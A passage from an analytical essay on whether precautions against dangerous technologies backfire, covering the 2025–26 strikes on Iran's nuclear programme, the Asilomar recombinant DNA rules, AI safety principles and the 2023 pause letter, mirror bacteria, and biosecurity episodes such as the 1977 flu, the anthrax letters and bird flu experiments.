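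- American air raids in 1991 missed much of Iraq's programme. The inspectors who came after the war found and dismantled it.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes can halt a programme temporarily, but that countries with advanced capabilities may respond by intensifying their efforts. It also warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Because there are so few cases, most of them during wars, these conclusions are closer to an informed judgment than to a statistical result, and they provide little evidence of how often precautions in general backfire.

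### Iran since 2025

Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, according to the IAEA and Western governments (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*). A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 percent. The figures for its stockpile come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board in June 2026:

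| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235 | Iran's stock when the bombing began |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | not included |
| up to 2% | 49 | 2,391.1 kg |
| up to 5% | 19 | 6,024.4 kg |
| up to 20% | 4 | 184.1 kg |
| up to 60% | 0.7 | 440.9 kg |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 0.1 | none reported |

The stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as its benchmark for one weapon, so the stock would be enough for ten if enriched further.

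Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. But the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, because for years Iran had failed to explain nuclear material and work at undeclared sites.

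The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants (Iran International, 2025, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*). In December 2025 the Israeli research institute INSS (2025) reported that the IAEA had seen no sign of renewed enrichment in satellite images.

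The strikes also ended most inspections. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September it agreed on a way for inspectors to return, but it cancelled the agreement in November after the IAEA's board demanded information about the stockpile.

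In February 2026 the agency noticed regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a longer war. The strikes damaged the entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and badly damaged a heavy-water plant.

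The IAEA inspected the Bushehr power station in early June 2026, but none of the bombed sites. On 9 September its board referred the dispute to the UN Security Council, a step it had last taken against Iran two decades earlier (ABC News, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry replied that any non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua, 2026, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*).

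That explains why inspectors cannot enter the bombed sites, but it does not explain the whole dispute. Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the agency's board issued its finding against Iran a day before the bombing began. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that there is now no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. Even so, before the bombing, inspectors could visit every declared enrichment plant then operating and measure what it produced.

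In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the highly enriched uranium survived in the Isfahan tunnels and at Natanz, the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda reported in September. It cannot confirm this without a visit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge programme.

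Iran's intentions are even less clear. Its leaders insist the programme is peaceful, but in November Iran raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). This could be a real plan or a bargaining position, since the United States was demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war.

The strikes have almost certainly delayed any large Iranian weapons programme, because they destroyed most of the machinery. A small programme is harder to rule out. Iraq in 1981 had no enrichment plants and little experience, and it took a decade to come close to a bomb. Iran already knows how to enrich uranium and may still have enough for several weapons that needs only a little more enrichment. A few hundred surviving centrifuges in a tunnel could finish the job, and the attacks have given Iran's leaders a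 stronger reason to want a deterrent. If they do build a bomb, it will be hard to show that they would have stopped at 60 percent enrichment without the strikes.

Matthew Kroenig argues that the attacks will make other leaders hesitate to start an illegal weapons programme. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes this. CNAS's *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025) points out that most of the countries that might seek nuclear weapons are American allies and partners. The United States is unlikely to bomb them, so the attacks would do little to deter them.

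## Asilomar and limits that scientists set for themselves

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain genetic experiments, because a new kind of bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, they all complied. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

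The Asilomar conference is the best-known case of self-governance, meaning limits that researchers or companies set for themselves, without legal force. The laboratory accidents its organizers feared never happened, so the conference did not hasten the danger they had in mind. Critics say the scientists let a dangerous field grow faster by discussing only such accidents and keeping lawmakers away. They are right that the agenda was narrow.

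### Splicing genes

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. They cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, which recognize particular sequences and can leave short "sticky" ends that attach to matching ends on other DNA. A researcher can splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign gene and may make the protein the gene encodes.

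The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", since one of the viruses that biologists were handling might turn out to cause cancer in people (quoted in Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg saw little danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

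Two years later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) made gene splicing much easier. They gave *E. coli* a plasmid that made it resistant to an antibiotic, and with another of Berg's students they put frog DNA into the bacterium. Biologists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

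### The moratorium

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- Making plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

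Scientists could still splice other animal DNA into bacteria, but the committee asked them to weigh such plans carefully. It admitted that it had few data and was acting on possible risks. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the appeal with the physicists' failed attempt in 1939 to stop publishing on fission. The biologists had several advantages. Their appeal came from some of the most eminent people in the field, whereas Szilard had been a refugee without a secure post. They also asked for less, and Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the committee kept its list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. Everyone expected the pause to be brief, and a laboratory that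 waited lost little ground if its competitors waited too.

The pause did not cover patents, and in November 1974 Stanford applied for one on the technique that Cohen and Boyer had developed, although both had signed the July letter. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes Berg's worry that news of the application would derail the discussion of safety. Few people at Asilomar knew about the application. Cohen later argued that Stanford could make the field safer by requiring licensees to follow the safety rules.

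### Matching containment to risk

Scientists, lawyers and 16 journalists attended the conference, which ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Its main idea was that experiments with a higher estimated risk should have stronger containment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside it. The levels below come from *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues.

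| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Putting DNA from most cold-blooded animals into bacteria | As above, plus restricted access and no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | As above, plus gloves, air pressure below that outside, and weakened bacteria |
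| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The scientists agreed to defer some experiments. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The organizers doubted that the participants would agree, and planned to present the rules as their own statement without a vote. The participants insisted on voting and approved the rules overwhelmingly. A law professor had frightened many of them the evening before with a talk on who would be liable if somebody fell ill. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but voted against the rules, as did Cohen.

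An NIH committee spent the rest of 1975 turning the rules into detailed guidelines, which the agency issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At level EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

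Within six months the guidelines needed revision. Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the drafters should have consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic pathogen. But NIH had included no procedure for changing the guidelines, and looser ones did not take effect until 2 January 1979. These exempted many experiments, and NIH relaxed them much further in the early 1980s.

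LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines set research back by two or three years at most.

### Testing the charge

The organizers acted to prevent the accidental creation and release of harmful organisms. That danger did not come sooner, grow or spread, so the precaution cannot have accelerated it. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists had carried out millions of experiments in twenty years without any documented harm to public health. Both had helped to organize Asilomar, but critics could easily have disproved their claim by pointing to a single outbreak. Grace, who had no such stake, concludes that the feared dangers were "close to non-existent".

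The risk of each experiment was so small that even millions of them added up to very little. Good containment probably doesn't explain the lack of accidents, because the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their makers believed, and organisms did get out. In 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Many of the critics have other dangers in mind. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the military use of gene splicing. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but they did not invite him. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, objected that an agenda built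 around experiments scientists wanted to do "takes no cognizance of commercial ventures or other possible non-academic uses or misuses".

*CRISPR Democracy*, by J. Benjamin Hurlbut and his co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a related complaint. It calls the Asilomar that scientists like to remember a "mythic construct" and argues that a wider public should help decide what gene editing is for. Berg and Singer reply that the organizers deliberately left out ethics because time was short and genetically engineering people was still a distant prospect.

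That is a fair reason to leave subjects off a three-day agenda, but it doesn't explain why nobody organized a second meeting on them. Still, leaving a danger off the agenda is different from accelerating it. The Soviet leadership had approved its secret expansion of biological weapons work by the end of 1971, more than two years before Berg's letter. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month later. The convention lacked inspections, and a conference of molecular biologists could not have added them.

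Grace reports one possible harm. Baltimore thinks worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural pathogens, which he still considered the more effective weapons. Grace could not tell how large this effect was.

### Keeping legislation away

Krimsky and Susan Wright, another historian of the period, also argue that self-governance protected the field from outside control. Avoiding legislation was certainly one of the scientists' motives. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later recollection that researchers feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, and none passed.

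Whether this made the field grow faster depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative was silence, self-governance slowed the field down. The public alarm came largely from the scientists' own warnings, so if Berg's committee had never written its letter, Congress might have had no bills to consider, and the research would have gone ahead without the delay of two or three years.

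If the scientists had raised the alarm and then failed to agree on rules, Congress would have been more likely to act. Some of the bills contained heavy penalties. Compared with this outcome, Asilomar probably did speed up research. Wright and Krimsky's argument is strongest in this comparison, but it is still uncertain. Fredrickson attributes much of the bills' failure to lobbying by scientists, and Berg thought people lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technology might make money.

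Legislation might not have slowed the field much either. In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped recombinant DNA work for three months while a citizens' board studied it. The city then banned research that required P4 containment and made the NIH guidelines binding on other recombinant DNA research. Baltimore, who worked at MIT, complained to its provost, "We need to be cloning now."

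But Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that companies came to like these rules. Biogen knew that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere, but chose the city in 1980 because it was near the universities and the political fight there was over. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, angry residents drove another company away. About ninety communities around Boston have since passed similar rules, and the area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Cambridge is unusual, and a national law might have been much harsher, but the city's history is evidence against the assumption that binding rules would have held the industry back.

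### What gave the rules force

The moratorium worked without any penalty for breaking it, but it lasted only seven months. Fredrickson writes that by the spring of 1976 the agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". NIH then made its guidelines a condition of funding, so scientists who broke them could lose the money that paid for their laboratories.

Some researchers still broke the NIH rules. In early 1977 researchers at UCSF who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the results for about a month after learning of the mistake, though they eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". NIH was stricter in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles tried without permission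 to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. NIH reduced his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

Researchers also found legal ways around the rules. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his gene-copying experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. Boyer's new company, Genentech, built an artificial insulin gene from chemicals because the guidelines targeted natural DNA that might contain unknown viruses. A well-designed rule should encourage methods like Genentech's, which avoided the hazard as well as the restrictions.

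Scientists who govern themselves also have a stake in finding their own work safe, and Asilomar did not really test this weakness. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and the organizer Maxine Singer all noticed that their colleagues thought their own experiments were safe but other people's might not be. The biologists gave up a few experiments for a few months. If the evidence had pointed to a serious danger and the safe course had been to abandon the field, their careers would have depended on concluding otherwise. Grace doubts that anyone can say what they would have done.

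### Principles for artificial intelligence

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. One was that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk of its newer rival OpenAI.

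The biologists of 1975 had listed experiments that nobody should do. The AI principles contained no such list, and nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories followed them. A laboratory director could sign, compete as hard as before, and sincerely believe that only other laboratories were cutting corners. The principles therefore did more to reassure people than to restrain them. There is little sign that they made the competition worse, since the companies had other reasons to compete. AI companies' later scaling policies, which tie safeguards to what a model can do, are closer to the 1975 scheme, though the companies write the policies themselves.

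In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the institute made a much more specific request in an open letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

No leading company announced a pause. In April, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but it was following its own schedule, not responding to the letter. In May, Google said it was training a new model, Gemini.

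The signatories' later actions varied a great deal. Bengio turned most of his attention to safety and later led an international scientific report on AI risks. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced it in July and released its first model in November. That model was weaker than GPT-4, so he did not break the terms of the pause, but he had joined the race that the letter asked others to leave. Some people suspected that he wanted time to catch up. The letter can't have caused xAI's creation, because the company already existed, and nobody has shown that the letter accelerated AI in any other way.

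The letter failed mainly because the people who needed to stop had not agreed to do so. The heads of the leading companies did not sign, and the institute had no equivalent of NIH's grants to offer or withhold. The companies also had far more to lose by pausing than the scientists did in 1974. A company that stopped for six months risked losing customers, staff and investors to any rival that carried on, and could not easily have checked whether its rivals had stopped.

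### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have since tried to set a limit much earlier. Many biological molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and short pieces of mirror DNA.

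In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating a mirror bacterium, and supported the warning with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. The group thought making one would take at least a decade and a large investment. They recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell herself, gave up the work.

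In February 2025, 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting on the future of biotechnology, and mirror life was one of the subjects. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the meeting. Scientists held further meetings on mirror life in Paris in June and in Manchester in September.

Scientists largely agreed that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about how far short of that research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some scientists want to stop before anyone builds a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, since it would be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Others reply that a mirror ribosome would be the best way to make the drugs, and that a ban would give up real benefits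 to prevent a remote danger.

By publishing the warning, the group also told potential attackers that mirror bacteria might make a devastating weapon. This risk seems acceptable because making mirror bacteria would take specialists in several fields years of work, and those specialists were the people most likely to see the warning. The same article would have been far more dangerous to publish if the group had waited until mirror bacteria were easy to make.

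The limit has a good chance of holding for now. It forbids something specific that few laboratories are close to making, and no product depends on it. Funders could enforce the limit much as NIH enforced its guidelines. But most biologists have given up almost nothing so far, because they could not have made a mirror bacterium anyway. The limit will be harder to maintain if drug companies start to profit from mirror molecules and the remaining steps to a living mirror cell become cheap.

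## Research and warnings meant to protect against epidemics and biological attack

Scientists usually have to grow a microbe to make a vaccine against it, and officials have to describe a weapon to warn the public about it. Critics blame precautions like these for a worldwide flu epidemic in 1977, al-Qaeda's attempt to make biological weapons, and the anthrax letters of 2001. They also fear that experiments with bird flu could start a pandemic. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

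| Episode | How the precaution may have backfired | What followed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 influenza | Vaccine researchers released a stored virus | A mild worldwide epidemic | Strong for a human source, fair for vaccine work, thin for a link to the 1976 swine flu alarm |
| Al-Qaeda's programme | Public warnings drew attention to biological weapons | A small programme that failed | Good that the warnings had some influence |
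| Anthrax letters | A defence programme supplied the bacteria and the skill | Five deaths | Good for the source of the bacteria, weaker for the FBI's suspect |
| Bird flu experiments | Researchers made the feared virus first and revealed that it was possible | No known outbreak | Certain that they made it, disputed how much risk this added |

### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977 a strain of influenza appeared at almost the same time in three parts of northeastern China. The Soviet Union was the first country to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), so people called it Russian flu. It belonged to the H1N1 subtype, which had disappeared from people in 1957. Most people who caught it were 26 or younger, since older people had already been exposed to H1N1. It spread around the world but was mild, killing fewer than 5 people in 100,000, compared with about 6 in an ordinary flu season.

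Flu viruses make copying errors as they multiply, so a strain that keeps spreading changes noticeably from year to year. The H1N1 strain that reappeared in 1977 had hardly changed since about 1950. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared one of its surface proteins with those of older strains and found the closest matches in viruses collected in the United States and Italy between 1948 and 1951. They counted four differences among the protein's 566 amino acids, although the percentage they gave implies about nine. Either number is far too small for a virus that had been infecting people or animals for 27 years. Some early researchers suggested that it had survived in natural ice or in an animal in which it barely evolved, but storage in a laboratory freezer is a much simpler explanation.

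Some people have suspected that the virus was a weapon, although a mild flu makes a poor one and the Soviet biological weapons programme mostly used flu research as a cover story for other work. They suspected it because the programme was huge and the virus struck people of military age, including 3,280 cadets who fell ill in nine days at the US Air Force Academy.

A laboratory accident is another possibility. The WHO ruled it out at the time because laboratories in China and the Soviet Union said they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time, but they had an obvious reason to say so. The near-simultaneous outbreaks in three places are stronger evidence against a single accident.

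Rozo and Gronvall think vaccine work is more likely. Some flu vaccines contain weakened live virus, and many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, as the viruses in such vaccines typically do. Almost 40,000 Soviet children took part in live flu vaccine trials between 1962 and 1973, and Chinese scientists ran trials too. A factory in Odessa mass-produced a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977, though production might have started in response to the outbreak. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu told an American colleague, Peter Palese, that the virus came from vaccine trials in which several thousand military recruits were exposed to live H1N1. Chu was well placed to know, but the statement is second-hand and nobody has published records of the trial.

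The suspected link to swine flu begins at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, where an H1N1 virus from pigs infected about 230 soldiers and killed one in early 1976. Scientists associated this kind of virus with the pandemic of 1918. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that he heard about the virus on 13 February, the day The New York Times printed his article predicting that a pandemic might be close. He pressed for immediate vaccination. The United States vaccinated 43 million people, then stopped when no cases appeared outside the base and some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

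Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, describes a WHO meeting in April 1976 at which experts urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the swine strain, because the vaccine virus might spread. They gave this warning because they had heard that several investigators outside Western Europe planned to make and test such vaccines. A year later, H1N1 was circulating again.

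The escaped virus, however, was not the swine strain the experts had warned about. Rozo and Gronvall suggest that researchers took an H1N1 virus from about 1950 out of storage and exposed vaccinated volunteers to it to test the new vaccines. This would explain why such an old strain turned up so soon after the alarm, though there may not have been quite enough time for such a trial. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, the small genetic differences suggest that the virus escaped about a year before anyone detected it, only a few months after Fort Dix. Such estimates can easily be wrong by several months.

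People almost certainly released the virus, and more likely than not they were working on a vaccine. The link to swine flu is only plausible, because Soviet and Chinese scientists had been testing live flu vaccines for years and might have used the old strain anyway. Some scholars are more confident about the release. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, from January 2026, treats it as an established accident during laboratory activities.

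Rozo and Gronvall wrote partly to show that the 1977 flu epidemic has little bearing on modern experiments with dangerous viruses, and they thank Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of those experiments, for his comments. Readers may therefore want to discount their doubts about a laboratory accident. But their own explanation reflects worse on the precaution than an accident would. If they are right, an attempt to protect people from flu caused an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened, and the virus's descendants were still infecting people more than 25 years later.

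### Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons

In a message dated 15 April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, told al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atef, that he had been reading about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked them until "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy they were to make. The message was among the files on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after American forces drove the Taliban from the city in 2001. The seller said the computers came from Atef's office.

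The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan.

This is unusually direct evidence of an information hazard, since one of the programme's founders explained in private where the idea came from. But Zawahiri can't have been entirely right, because al-Qaeda had a committee on weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026)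 also describes the ambition as longstanding. The warnings probably steered al-Qaeda towards biology when it was already looking for a weapon that could kill many people.

The programme, code-named "Yogurt", began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist called Abdur Rauf Ahmed, travelled to Europe and asked for more money, but could not get a strain of anthrax that causes disease. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American invasion in October 2001 forced him to leave, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

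Accounts differ on how much al-Qaeda achieved. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* says the group developed several agents, including botulinum toxin, and an American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies first thought. But the group is not known to have hurt anyone with a biological weapon.

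The officials who gave the warnings were also wrong about how easy the weapons were to make. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment, yet the anthrax it tried to spread in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. If Zawahiri believed what he had heard, that might help explain why he expected results from a few thousand dollars. Officials could have argued for vaccines and better disease surveillance without saying that such weapons were simple to make, and their warnings would have been more accurate.

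### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which American scientists used to test vaccines, although the notes inside the letters included the words "Allah is great" and many people suspected al-Qaeda.

The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent much of his career developing anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. Investigators believed that his vaccine work was in trouble and that he hoped an attack would revive support for it. As evidence against him, they cited his late nights alone in the laboratory shortly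 before the mailings and genetic variants in the mailed spores that matched those in a flask in his care.

In 2011 a committee of the National Academies found this last piece of evidence weaker than the FBI had suggested. The match was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and the committee said the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. The committee did not review the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's emails and working hours, and did not judge whether he was guilty. More than a hundred other people had access to material from the flask, and investigators had to rule them out by ordinary detective work. Some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he did it.

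The case against biodefence research depends only partly on Ivins's guilt. Few laboratories held the Ames strain, and many of them held it for defensive work, so the bacteria probably came from a defence programme even if the FBI chose the wrong man. If so, a programme meant to protect against anthrax attacks supplied the bacteria for one. Without it, the attacker would have had to find another strain, and Rauf's experience shows that this difficulty could stop a motivated person.

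The government responded by expanding the same kind of research. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that the number of laboratories at the highest level of containment had risen from 5 before the attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. At the next level down, the number of laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

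This growth raised the total risk unless the average laboratory became about three times as safe. Congress tightened the rules after 2001, requiring laboratories to register and the FBI to check the people who worked with these agents, but nobody has good enough data to say whether this made up for the growth. Laboratories have made serious mistakes. In 2014 dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and in 2015 the Army discovered that one of its sites had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories for years. Nobody fell ill in either case, and no one has repeated the 2001 attack.

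The expansion also paid for vaccines, drugs and laboratories that are useful in natural outbreaks. The letters are decent evidence that defensive research can arm an attacker, but it is much less clear that the larger programme has made another attack more likely.

### Making bird flu spread between mammals

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but about 59 percent of those with known infections had died by the early 2010s. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Tokyo separately produced H5N1 viruses that passed between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in flu experiments. They hoped to identify genetic changes that health officials could look for in wild viruses. Research that gives a microbe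 a new or stronger ability is called gain-of-function research. Most of it is harmless.

Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. When the two groups tried to publish, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked journals to leave out key details in case somebody used them to make a weapon. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that it lasted more than eight months. The board changed its mind after the groups revised their papers, and the journals published them.

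By then secrecy could achieve little. Fouchier had already told a conference that it could be done, and the dispute had publicized the experiments to people who would never have read a virology journal. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that the mutations in Fouchier's virus also existed in nature, though not all in one strain. This was a reason to worry about wild bird flu, and it meant that a skilled attacker might have found them without Fouchier's help.

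Supporters say the experiments raise awareness of the threat and help scientists prepare vaccines. Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues (2014), many of whom worked at WHO flu centres, gave examples in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* of how data from such studies had helped them choose viruses for stockpiled vaccines. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had still not materialized. Both could be right, because a study can help scientists choose a virus for one vaccine without changing how well the world copes with a pandemic. Justifying a large risk would require that broader benefit.

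Estimates of that risk differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby used past infections among laboratory workers to estimate that work on a transmissible, deadly flu had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting one. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had extra protections, including vaccinated staff, and calculated that a worker there would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

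Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to a very careful one. But his result, an interval more than twice the age of the universe, is not credible as an estimate of how often people make mistakes. He multiplied several small probabilities together, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A careless manager or a badly trained worker can cause several to fail at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more believable, though it too rests on few recorded infections and on guesses about how well a ferret virus would spread among people.

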